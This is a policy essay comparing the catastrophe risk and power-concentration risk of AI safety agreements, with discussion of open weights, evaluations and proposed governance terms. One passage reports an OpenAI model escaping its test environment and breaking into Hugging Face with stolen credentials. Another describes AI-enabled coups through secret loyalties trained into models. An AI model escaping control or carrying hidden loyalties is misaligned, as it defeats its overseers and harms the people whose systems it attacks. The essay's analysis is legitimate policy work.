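A safety agreement could be worth joining even if it shuts out some rivals, as long as it prevents something much worse. But even a fair agreement could be a mistake if slowing everyone else helps one lab or government gain lasting control, so people who take both dangers seriously have to compare them.

### Comparing the two losses

Suppose a safety agreement lowers the chance of a catastrophe by *a* and raises the chance that a small group gains lasting domination by *b*. Call the loss from the catastrophe *C* and the loss from domination *D*. The agreement does more good than harm if

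*aC* > *bD*

If the two outcomes would be equally bad, only *a* and *b* matter. Suppose the agreement cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to 8 percent, so *a* is 2 points. Someone should then join only if they think *b*, the increase in the chance of domination, is less than 2 points.

These two people agree about how dangerous AI is and how much the agreement would help, and disagree only about how the agreement would affect the distribution of power. An open-weights advocate who refuses to sign may be just as worried about AI as those asking them to. Proving to this advocate that the risk is really 20 percent wouldn't help persuade them to sign, unless the agreement would also remove more of that risk.

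People can also disagree about how bad each outcome would be. Someone who thinks human extinction would be twice as bad as a permanent dictatorship should join even when *b* is 3 points, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Someone who expects most catastrophes to leave survivors who could rebuild, but expects an AI-run dictatorship never to fall, would lean against joining.

Either number could also be negative. Amodei says the form of pacing he prefers would mainly hold back the leading labs. If he is right, *b* is negative, and people who fear concentration should want the agreement for that reason alone. But if an agreement slowed careful labs while careless ones overtook them, *a* would be negative.

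The formula is too simple because each danger can cause the other. After an AI-assisted attack that killed many people, a government might take emergency control of AI and keep it. Suppose half of the catastrophes that the agreement prevents would have ended this way. Preventing them removes 1 point of domination risk, so *b* falls from 3 points to 2 and the choice becomes even. Domination can also lead to catastrophe. A government that expects its rival to gain permanent control has a strong reason to skip safety tests, and a small group that nobody can overrule may make a terrible mistake.

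### Bostrom on races and monopoly

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, examined both dangers in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He used "openness" mainly to mean publishing code and scientific ideas promptly. Such publication gives competitors more than weights alone do, because it includes the methods for building the next model.

His greatest concern was that openness would narrow the gap between competitors. Suppose a lab finishes a very advanced AI but needs six more months to build and test controls for it. The lab can take that time if it leads by a year, but if it leads by only a month, waiting would put it behind a less careful competitor. The same problem arises if a safety measure makes the AI much slower. As the number of competitors grows, it becomes more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and harder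 for all of them to agree not to. An early essay on the Future of Life Institute's website similarly warned that open-source AI would let the most careless person in the world set the speed of research.

Open-weight developers are probably not the main reason a leading lab can't pause today, since other closed labs are closer behind. Open-weight developers would matter more if the closed labs agreed to pause together. Someone outside the agreement could then catch up in about the time that open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which would limit how long the pause could last.

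Bostrom accepted that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolize the benefits of AI, and he called this effect attractive. But he thought the effect depended on what AI developers lacked. If they mainly lack computing power, sharing ideas gives more influence to those already rich and powerful. If they mainly lack one last insight, sharing everything else could let a tiny group add the missing piece and take control. The enormous cost of training suggests that computing power is now the bigger constraint, which supports Amodei's argument about chips.

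Bostrom also worried that openness would make a "singleton" less likely. This is his term for a world in which a single body makes decisions at the highest level and so can solve global problems. A singleton could be democratic, so opposing rule by a small group doesn't require opposing a singleton. Bostrom thought people could sensibly want one because many independent powers might be unable to stop a disaster that all of them wanted to avoid. Someone who distrusts gatekeepers would reply that a world government would be harder to escape than any other gatekeeper.

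Bostrom tentatively concluded that closer competition would be bad overall for reducing existential risk, the risk of extinction or permanent ruin for humanity. He thought people who cared mainly about those alive today might reasonably favour openness, since faster progress could save some of them. He thought nearly everyone should favour openness about safety methods. He also noted that a lab's early openness is not a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, because the lab can become secretive later, roughly as OpenAI went on to do.

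People who worried about AI safety already disagreed about openness in 2016. Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create advanced AI in a few hands.

### How a small group could seize power

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, makes the fear of domination more specific. People who seize power usually need soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the state running, and either group can refuse. If AI could do those jobs, a coup would need far fewer willing people.

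Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey that one person instead of the law. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a loyalty into its models that would remain after the army or government adopted the models. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at cyberattack, strategy or weapons design.

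Open weights would help mostly by preventing one group from having sole access to a model. Researchers could also search published weights for secret loyalties, although they might not find them. Publishing a model would not stop a president whose drones obeyed every order. It would also come too late if a lab's leaders had used the model for a coup before releasing it.

The authors recommend that developers share AI capabilities with several independent stakeholders, so that no small group has exclusive access. A legislature could, for instance, have the same model as the executive it oversees. This requires giving access to only a handful of trusted users, whereas publishing the weights would give the model to everyone. The authors also want independent audits for secret loyalties, and security strong enough to stop even a company's senior executives from obtaining versions without safeguards.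 Such security is hard to combine with publishing the same model's weights.

An open-weights advocate could object that somebody has to choose the stakeholders and could later remove them. But the report shows that people can take the danger of domination very seriously and still recommend something much narrower than open weights. In a post presenting the report, Davidson suggests that the risk of coups might persuade people to slow AI development even when the risk of losing control of AI does not. A slowdown could reduce both dangers, as long as the people enforcing it couldn't secretly exempt themselves.

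### When a balance of power is stable

Altman in 2015 and Zuckerberg in 2026 both hoped that many people with powerful AI would keep each other in check. Such a balance is likely to last only under certain conditions:

- Defence keeps pace with attack.
- Many actors have comparable means, so none can overpower the rest.
- Victims can identify their attackers, who therefore have to fear punishment.

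Bostrom doubted that having many AIs would be enough. AIs built from the same code may all share the same flaw, and openness makes shared code more likely. He also thought that a balance among powerful AIs might not last without a state strong enough to enforce the law. He compared a world without such a state to seventeenth-century Europe, with AIs as the strong states and human populations as small principalities looking for a protector.

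Cyberattack and biological attack differ a good deal on these conditions:

| Condition | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Defence keeps pace | Often possible, but many organizations repair software slowly | Unlikely at present, since vaccines and treatments take so long |
| Comparable means | Partly met, since open models trail closed ones by months | Of little use, since having the same tools doesn't protect anyone from infection |
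| Identifiable attackers | Difficult, and harder when the attacker runs a private copy | Difficult, and possibly too late to limit the harm |

### Four to seven months in cyber

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in their ability to carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the gap at 4 to 7 months. The gap was 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

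The estimate comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also asked models to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older.

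No one defended the simulated network, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so these results don't show how well they would do against a well-protected company. AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. More importantly, it compared them with closed models that came before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which showed a large jump in ability when AISI tested them in April 2026.

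Later tests suggest that open models had not yet made that jump. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far below the best closed models. In the second test in the table, models try to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The closed models' score on that test comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

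| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Score on browser flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 32% |
| Best US closed models | 28.5 | 76.2% |

K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven out of ten. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of browser attack, which the best closed models managed for about half the flaws. The institutes call their results preliminary, and they had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure full ability. Nobody can say how many months behind K3 is until an open model matches the closed models it trailed.

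AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in a company's software, and an open model that can find it arrives four to seven months later. The company is safe from anyone using the open model if it repairs the flaw within three months, but is exposed for five to eight months if it takes a year. Attackers might not need much money. AISI estimated that one full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

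But defenders can use this time only if they have access to the closed model or someone tells them about the flaws. The lag also gives the closed labs, and any government that controls them, several months in which nobody else has an equally good tool for attack. Safety advocates count those months as a benefit when they estimate *a*, and people who fear domination count them as a danger when they estimate *b*. The lag would matter much more if AI were improving itself quickly.

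### The defence of Hugging Face

Advocates of open weights often cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as evidence that defenders need open models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that the company used one, but for a narrower purpose than some reports suggested.

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models the company did not name to sort through warnings, first flagged the intrusion. Staff then tried to use frontier models through commercial services to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers and did in hours what would usually take days. This also avoided sending the stolen passwords and other sensitive data to an outside provider.

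Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that GLM-5.2 also helped detect the attack, but Hugging Face said only that it used the model for the later analysis. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let his staff do this work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks concluded that American models shouldn't refuse tasks that Chinese models handle without difficulty.

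Hugging Face was more cautious, writing that the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. A closed lab could solve part of the problem by approving security teams in advance and relaxing its filters for them. But those teams would still have to send sensitive data to the lab and would depend on its permission in an emergency.

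This is one case, and the company's business depends on open models. The case is good evidence that an open model can help a defender who has the chips to run it, but it can't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers, because nobody has counted the attacks in which criminals used open models.

The OpenAI agents behind the attack on Hugging Face ran on a closed model. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), the model escaped from its test environment, exploited a previously unknown flaw and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems. Keeping the weights private did not prevent this, though it may have made the attacker easier to identify. Hugging Face didn't know which model was responsible when it disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI published its own disclosure on 21 July, according to SANS Internet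 Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

OpenAI could examine its own systems, but the developer of GLM-5.2 would have had no records to search if a criminal had run the attack on a private copy of the model. Investigators could still have followed other evidence, such as the servers and accounts the attacker used, though they might never have found the culprit.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

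A balance of power looks much less stable in biology. In its July statement, Anthropic cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development of COVID-19 vaccines, as an example of how slow defence is even when it goes well. The first vaccines arrived about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and giving them to enough people took longer. Better air filtering and faster vaccine production, which Buterin wants, would narrow the gap between attack and defence, but few places have them yet.

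Attackers may also stay hidden for years. After someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the FBI took almost seven years to name a suspect publicly. The threat of punishment wouldn't stop someone who was willing to die.

If attack stays easier than defence, giving more people the means to attack increases the danger. Suppose each person or group able to cause a pandemic has a 0.1 percent chance of doing so in a given year, by accident or on purpose. With 10 such people or groups, the yearly chance of a pandemic is about 1 percent. With 1,000, it is about 63 percent. Bostrom makes the same argument without numbers.

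All this assumes that AI gives people the means. The best test so far is a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on harmless tasks that resemble stages in making a virus. Of these, 77 could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet.

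Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the main series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be chance. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent) and generally got further through each task. When the researchers combined all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success less likely or more than twice as likely.

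The trial was too small to settle the matter, because so few people in either group succeeded. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the main series, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. The participants also had a laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to obtain. But they were beginners, and a trained biologist would more easily notice a model's mistakes.

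The researchers gave participants closed models without the usual safety classifiers, so the results are a rough guide to what an open-weight model of the same ability could have offered. The closed labs' Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial, and the result doesn't fit the suspicion that the labs support only research that makes AI look dangerous.

Models have improved since then. AISI reports that they now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended biology questions and solving laboratory problems. The research group SecureBio found in April 2026 that an early version of GPT-5.5 beat every human expert's score on its written biology tests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports the non-profit SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused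 none of the risky tasks SaferAI set.

These results are worrying, but a model that scores well on tests may not be much help in a laboratory. Models also did very well on biology tests in 2025, yet people in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Researchers would need to repeat the trial with 2026 models, including open ones, and with some trained biologists, to find out whether the gap between test scores and practical help has closed.

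### What a release adds

Releasing a dangerous model may add little danger if attackers already have something similar. Many researchers therefore ask about marginal risk, the risk that publishing a model adds to what closed models, older open models and other technologies already create.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned this into a test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Its six steps appear in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University:

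1. Specify who might do what harm, and how.
2. Estimate how much of that risk exists without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of how much risk the published weights would add.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to two harms. They found that open models added little risk from automated discovery of software flaws, partly because defenders could use AI too. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found considerable added risk and no easy defence. The software finding is from 2024, long before Mythos, so it needs rechecking for each much stronger model.

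Suppose 10 in every 1,000 would-be attackers would succeed with existing tools, and a new open model raises this to 11. The release adds one success per 1,000, even if all 11 successful attackers use the new model. A regulator might reasonably approve it. But if ten developers in turn each add one, the number rises from 10 to 20, although every release looked almost harmless. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends first setting a level of risk that society will tolerate.

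The marginal-risk test is hardest to pass for the most advanced model, because attackers have nothing like it yet. Releasing that model would also do the most to reduce its owner's power over others. A follower like Moonshot can often publish a model at little added risk, but doing so takes less power from the leading lab. The test doesn't resolve this conflict because, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves out both the benefits of publishing a model and the downsides of withholding it.

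Advocates could apply the same test to domination by asking how much power a lab gains from keeping a particular model private, compared with what it already has from its chips, its other models and its customers. The gain is small if three competitors sell equally good models, but it may be large if the lab has the only model that can break into most of the world's computers.

One open-weight developer has publicly accepted much of the case for caution. Z.AI, which makes GLM-5.2, wrote safety guidelines called the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) with the Chinese safety organization Concordia AI. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues count the spreading of power as a benefit of open weights. But because nobody can monitor or recall released weights, they also want developers to become cautious at a lower level of capability than they would with a closed model. They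 think that the attackers who could use the largest open models are mainly those with money and expertise, since running these models takes so many chips. They found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes humans more likely to lose control of AI, and promise to revisit this if evidence appears.

### Estimating with so little evidence

Nobody has shown that an open-weight model caused a catastrophe, and no company or government has used AI to gain lasting domination, so people judge both dangers from weaker examples. The Fable 5 order showed that a government could cut off a powerful model overnight, but the controls ended within weeks. The Hugging Face attack showed that an AI could break into a real company without human direction, but the company recovered.

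History is a partial guide to both dangers. Governments have often abused new powers, and small groups have often carried out coups, so it would be naive to assume that the people controlling advanced AI will behave well. But no dictatorship has yet been permanent, and the claim that AI would make one permanent is untested. Pandemics have killed millions, but no one has caused one with an AI model's help. Someone who dismisses either biological catastrophe or permanent AI dictatorship as speculation should be equally unsure about the other.

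Honest estimates of *a* and *b* will therefore cover wide ranges. Someone who thinks each could be anywhere from half a point to 4 points can't use the formula to decide whether to join an agreement, but can still use it to compare two versions of one. Suppose both versions would prevent the same catastrophes, but only one lets outsiders inspect what the labs do with their private models. If inspection makes domination less likely, that version is better whatever the exact numbers.

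## What terms of cooperation open-weights advocates could accept

Open-weight developers have signed safety agreements before. In Seoul in May 2024, Meta, Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) joined Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. But each company chose its own limits, and nobody could enforce them. Open-weights advocates have much more to lose from an agreement that lets someone else delay or stop a release.

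### Who signed what

The table covers four later initiatives. Individual employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", so its column lists only the senior people Willison names, and others at these companies may also have signed. The last column follows the European Commission's August 2025 list for its code of practice on general-purpose AI.

| Company | Open-weights letter | "Pacing the Frontier" | White House Accord | EU code |
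|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | None named | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | None named | Yes | No |
| Mistral | Yes | None named | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | None named | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | No | Dario Amodei and Jack Clark | Yes | Yes |
| Z.AI | No | None named | No | No |

The camps overlap a good deal. OpenAI and Google signed the open-weights letter although they keep their best models closed. Neither was among the first 25 signatories on 24 July (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*), but both are on the final list Microsoft published. Signing required little of them, because the letter is a request for help from policymakers and doesn't commit anyone to publish a model.

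Open-weight developers are also split over Europe's code. Mistral signed it, while Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty. Tse and colleagues explain that under the code, developers of openly licensed models that pose systemic risks must evaluate them, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Developers can meet these requirements and still publish their weights.

The White House Accord has become somewhat more specific since September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the six signatories would each hire an external auditor by the end of the year and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. Meta and Nvidia have therefore accepted outside scrutiny, at least when they hire the auditor and nobody can veto a release.

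### Telling principle from interest

How a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out. When a company's principles and interests recommend the same thing, its behaviour reveals little about which one it is following. It is more useful to look at cases where they conflict:

- Does the company publish weights when it could earn more by keeping them private?
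- Does it oppose concentrated power when the power would be its own?

Meta has done poorly on the first test so far. In July 2024 Zuckerberg explained that publishing the Llama models didn't undercut Meta's revenue, because selling access to models wasn't its business. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark as a closed model. It released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August, the day his long essay appeared.

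This record fits both a company that gives models away when doing so is cheap and one that became more cautious as its models became more dangerous. Meta could show which explanation is right by publishing a rule stating which test results would keep a model closed, and then releasing a valuable model that passed. Muse Glimmer is good evidence that Meta acts on principle only if Meta gave up substantial revenue by releasing it.

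The second test gives a more mixed result. In the essay, published by Meta, Zuckerberg opposes restrictions on foreign open models, even though they compete with Meta's own. He also defends distillation, but that mainly helps labs that are behind. He gives the independent directors power over release criteria and encourages other labs to do the same, but he acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled. Since he holds a majority of the votes, he can replace directors who disagree with him. It would be a stronger sign if he gave someone outside Meta a power he couldn't take back.

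Meta's motives don't refute its argument. A downloaded model would keep working through another Fable 5 shutdown whether Zuckerberg praised open weights out of conviction or to weaken OpenAI. A company's interests matter more when outsiders can't check what it says or need to predict what it will do. If Meta supports openness only because it is behind, it may stop publishing weights once it catches up. An agreement that relies on Meta to supply open models should therefore include a penalty for stopping.

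### Why the closed labs need outsiders

Lawfare reports that Anthropic's offer to slow down depends on other developers "at or near the frontier". This could give a strong open-weight developer a good deal of influence, because its refusal to join might be enough to keep Anthropic racing.

If open-weight models are four months behind and the closed labs slow to half speed while open-weight developers continue at full speed, the open-weight models catch up after 8 months. Measured in months of full-speed work, after *t* months the closed labs are at 4 + 0.5*t* and the open-weight developers are at *t*, and these are equal when *t* = 8.

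At that point, the frontier is where it would have been after four months without the agreement. The outsiders then advance it at full speed, so it stays only four months behind its original schedule. With a gentler slowdown, the outsiders would take longer to catch up, but the total delay would be the same. If the closed labs went at three-quarters speed, for example, the outsiders would need 16 months to catch up, and the delay would still be four months.

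But this assumes that outsiders make progress without copying frontier labs. AI Futures Project argues that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese labs, which would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Anthropic similarly claims that distillation and evasion of chip controls have helped Chinese labs stay close behind.

Suppose a share *c* of the outsiders' progress depends on copying, and that this part also falls to half speed. The outsiders then draw level after 8 / (1 − *c*) months:

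| Share of progress from copying | Outsiders' speed | Months to draw level | Delay gained by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8 | 4 months |
| A quarter | 87.5% | 10.7 | 5.3 months |
| Half | 75% | 16 | 8 months |
| All | 50% | Never | Keeps growing |

Nobody knows the true share. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, but his accusation doesn't show how much of K3's ability came from copying. The outsiders might also speed up if investors and researchers left the slower labs for them. If their speed rose by a quarter, the original eight months would shrink to a little over five.

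Closed labs can improve their position by persuading outsiders to join the agreement or by making their models harder to copy. Anthropic thinks action on distillation and chips might "lock in" an American lead of 12 to 24 months. With a 12-month lead, the half-speed agreement could last two years before independent outsiders caught up. Open-weights advocates would see such a lead as the concentration they fear, which gives the labs a reason to offer them something in return.

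### Open weights in exchange for a safe harbour

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes an antitrust safe harbour that would let labs cooperate on safety and against theft and distillation. In exchange, participating labs would have to release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each version passed an independent risk evaluation.

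The institute worries mainly about China. It reports that Chinese models had 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 percent for American ones. Chinese developers also tend to use more permissive licences. Among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81 percent of the Chinese models had one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29 percent of the American ones. The institute thinks American open releases are too irregular to plan around.

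Of the proposals, this one most directly answers the complaint that closed labs get permission to cooperate while everyone else gets nothing. It would also help secure the supply of future open models, which otherwise depends on a few companies' goodwill. But the released models would have to be competitive. If a lab published its models a year late when Chinese models were only four months behind, its release would start out eight months behind the Chinese ones. The institute admits that few models may be at once competitive, safe to publish and no threat to a lab's intellectual property.

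A lab could use the safe harbour immediately and then find reasons to postpone its releases. To prevent this, Congress could require a first release before the protection began, and end the protection for future conduct if the lab missed a release deadline for any reason other than a failed safety test. Congress would also need rules on licences, because a lab that published weights but demanded a large share of every host's revenue would keep much of its control over prices.

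Labs might also refuse the deal. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company needed no antitrust waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take data. If Congress gives labs this protection unconditionally, they will have little reason to offer open weights in exchange for it. The trade would then work only for something they still couldn't do without antitrust risk, such as agreeing on a joint pause.

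One antitrust expert the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted wanted frontier models regulated before release, because the developers had already shown that their incentives didn't protect the public. Congress could require open releases in such regulation without offering the labs an antitrust exemption, though they would presumably fight the requirement.

*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes a smaller obligation, under which a lab that released a frontier model would also have to publish a small version distilled from it, using the same data and objectives. Researchers could study the small model and use what they learned to make the large one safer. This would improve outside scrutiny at little risk, but a hospital that lost access to the frontier model couldn't replace it with the small one.

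### Checkpoints for the government

Instead of waiting periods, Zuckerberg proposes that labs give the government intermediate training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved before training is finished. Labs would also send engineers to help officials repair critical systems. Officials could start preparing months before release, and a developer could still publish the weights as soon as the model was ready.

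This should appeal to open-weight developers who object to delays, since it applies equally to open and closed models and gives nobody a veto. But the lack of a veto means it wouldn't be enough for a safety advocate. If officials found that a checkpoint could help someone make a pathogen, they could warn hospitals but couldn't stop the release.

It also does nothing about the concentration of power in the state, because the government would have every frontier model before the public did. Labs could reduce this problem by giving the same checkpoints to independent evaluators, and perhaps to congressional technical staff. Wider access would make theft more likely, but theft matters less for a model that the developer intends to publish.

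Zuckerberg is open to some delays. He writes that when American labs are more than a few months ahead, taking more time over new risks may lead to safer solutions. He also says that labs should "coordinate and adjust appropriately" if a self-improving AI shows signs of harmful behaviour. An agreement could turn these remarks into conditions, for example by allowing a short joint delay when independent testers confirm a specified danger, though Meta might not sign it.

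### Limits that only the leaders face

Amodei's preferred form of pacing would bind only the leading labs, so it addresses part of the concentration objection as long as open-weight developers are behind. But the leaders could still hoard their models. Two of AI Futures Project's tentative proposals address that problem better.

One proposal would require frontier companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers. They would have to use another 25 percent for safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A lab with 100,000 chips would have about 5,000 left for secret work on more capable models. The public would get more access to existing models, while the lab's private lead would grow more slowly.

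The other proposal would bar labs from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. The public could then often use a new model before its developer could use it to build the next one, which is nearly the reverse of what Zuckerberg fears.

The 70 percent rule would need adjusting for open-weight developers, however. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips but needs only 1,000 to serve customers, because most users run its models elsewhere. If those 1,000 had to make up 70 percent of the compute in use, the developer could use only about 430 chips for everything else. A fair version might exempt companies that publish their best model's weights, or count the computing that other people do with those weights toward the 70 percent.

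The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk instead of compute, with outside assessors judging how dangerous each company's work is. It concedes that a malicious government could abuse this system more easily. Officials could press assessors to fail a company they dislike, whereas a fixed compute limit would apply equally to every frontier company. People who fear state power should probably prefer the compute limit, even if it is a less precise way to limit risk.

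### A framework from an open-weight developer

The November 2026 framework by Z.AI and Concordia AI shows how much restraint one open-weight developer is willing to accept. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

| Zone | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Green | Publishes the weights |
| Yellow | Releases in stages or gives access only to selected users |
| Red | Suspends the release |

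The strictness of testing depends on how capable a model is compared with the best closed models. One that surpasses them needs the most intensive evaluation, including an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simple checks. Evaluators should also try to remove an open model's safeguards and measure what it can do without them.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI broadened access, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Because the company actually waited, this release is better evidence than a signed letter that open-weight developers can accept delay.

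The framework should also reassure people who fear permanent restrictions, because whether a release is acceptable depends partly on how well society could withstand the harm. A model that was too dangerous in March might be acceptable in December if hospitals and software companies improve their defences.

But the framework gives no numerical threshold for moving between zones and relies on "holistic judgment". Z.AI can apply it leniently to its own models, and a regulator could use the same wording to block a competitor's. Gatekeeping also remains, since someone chooses who gets access in the yellow zone. Developers would need to publish their reasons and let outsiders challenge them. Even so, the framework would be a good starting point for negotiations, because nobody can plausibly say that closed labs wrote it to destroy open weights.

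### Who chooses the evaluators and who pays them

Anthropic's choice of evaluators has already caused distrust. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes David Sacks calling METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Even if METR does excellent work, it could fail to convince people who believe this.

The draft bill Anthropic has shared with members of Congress would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department. Labs could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which relays a Politico story. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that such payments would create a conflict of interest.

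Evaluators paid by labs would probably have a conflict of interest if the labs could also choose whom to hire. An evaluator paid $10 million a year could report a serious problem in its first year and still receive the full fee, but it would lose $40 million over the next four years if the lab then hired someone else. Credit rating agencies faced a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products.

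A better arrangement would have every large developer pay into a common fund. A public body would pay evaluators from the fund and assign them to labs at random, so that labs and evaluators couldn't reward each other. This requires several competent evaluators, which may be hard to find given what ChinaTalk calls METR's "monopoly on trust". The public body would also have to be independent enough that the White House couldn't pick hostile evaluators for a company it disliked.

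The draft does more to limit the government's power over releases. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could block a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other agency could suspend it. The department would have to show that the model could soon cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, and that the cause would be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

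Advocates who disliked the sudden Fable 5 order should find this much easier to accept. They would still need to know how a judge would treat an open model that was safe when published but dangerous after someone modified it. If the law left this unclear, a cautious developer might not publish.

### Expiry dates and seats at the table

An expiry date would address the fear that temporary restrictions become permanent. Congress could write a pacing law or safe harbour to lapse unless renewed. The catch-up calculation suggests a first term of about eight months, because by then independent outsiders might have caught up and made the restriction useless.

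Expiry dates do sometimes take effect. The 2015 cybersecurity law on sharing threat information lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress did not revive it until weeks later. But politicians can also remove the dates. In 2006, Congress made permanent fourteen of the sixteen temporary surveillance provisions in the USA PATRIOT Act. Renewal would be a better check if the law also required evaluators to publish what the slowdown had achieved and gave open-weight developers enough data to dispute the findings.

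Open-weight developers would also want seats on any body that set the rules, with enough votes to influence its decisions. On a nine-member board divided equally among closed labs, open-weight developers and independent members, the closed labs would need two votes from the other groups for a majority.

The hard part is deciding who counts as an open-weight developer. OpenAI, Google and Meta all publish some weights, so they could claim seats meant for their competitors. It would make more sense to reserve those seats for companies whose most capable model is open. But many of the strongest of these companies are Chinese, and Congress is unlikely to give them a vote on American rules. An American board might therefore represent open weights quite well and still leave out the developers most likely to overtake labs that slow down.

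Adding competitors would also make the body more like a cartel in one respect, because customers can go elsewhere if three labs agree to limit output, but not if all their competitors join. Mondaq advises companies to keep making their own decisions and to check whether their cooperation excludes others. A broad body could do this by setting common tests and leaving each company to decide its own training budget and release dates. If development itself is to be limited, a public law would be safer than a vote among competitors.

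### Objections that no terms can meet

Some people reject any authority over releases, however fair or temporary. One commenter on the AI Futures Project blog wrote that AI development "should be unrestricted" and that only users should be liable for harm. Better evaluators or more board seats wouldn't persuade this commenter, because even a board with excellent members could block a release. Someone who thinks catastrophic AI risks are imaginary also has no reason to accept even a small delay.

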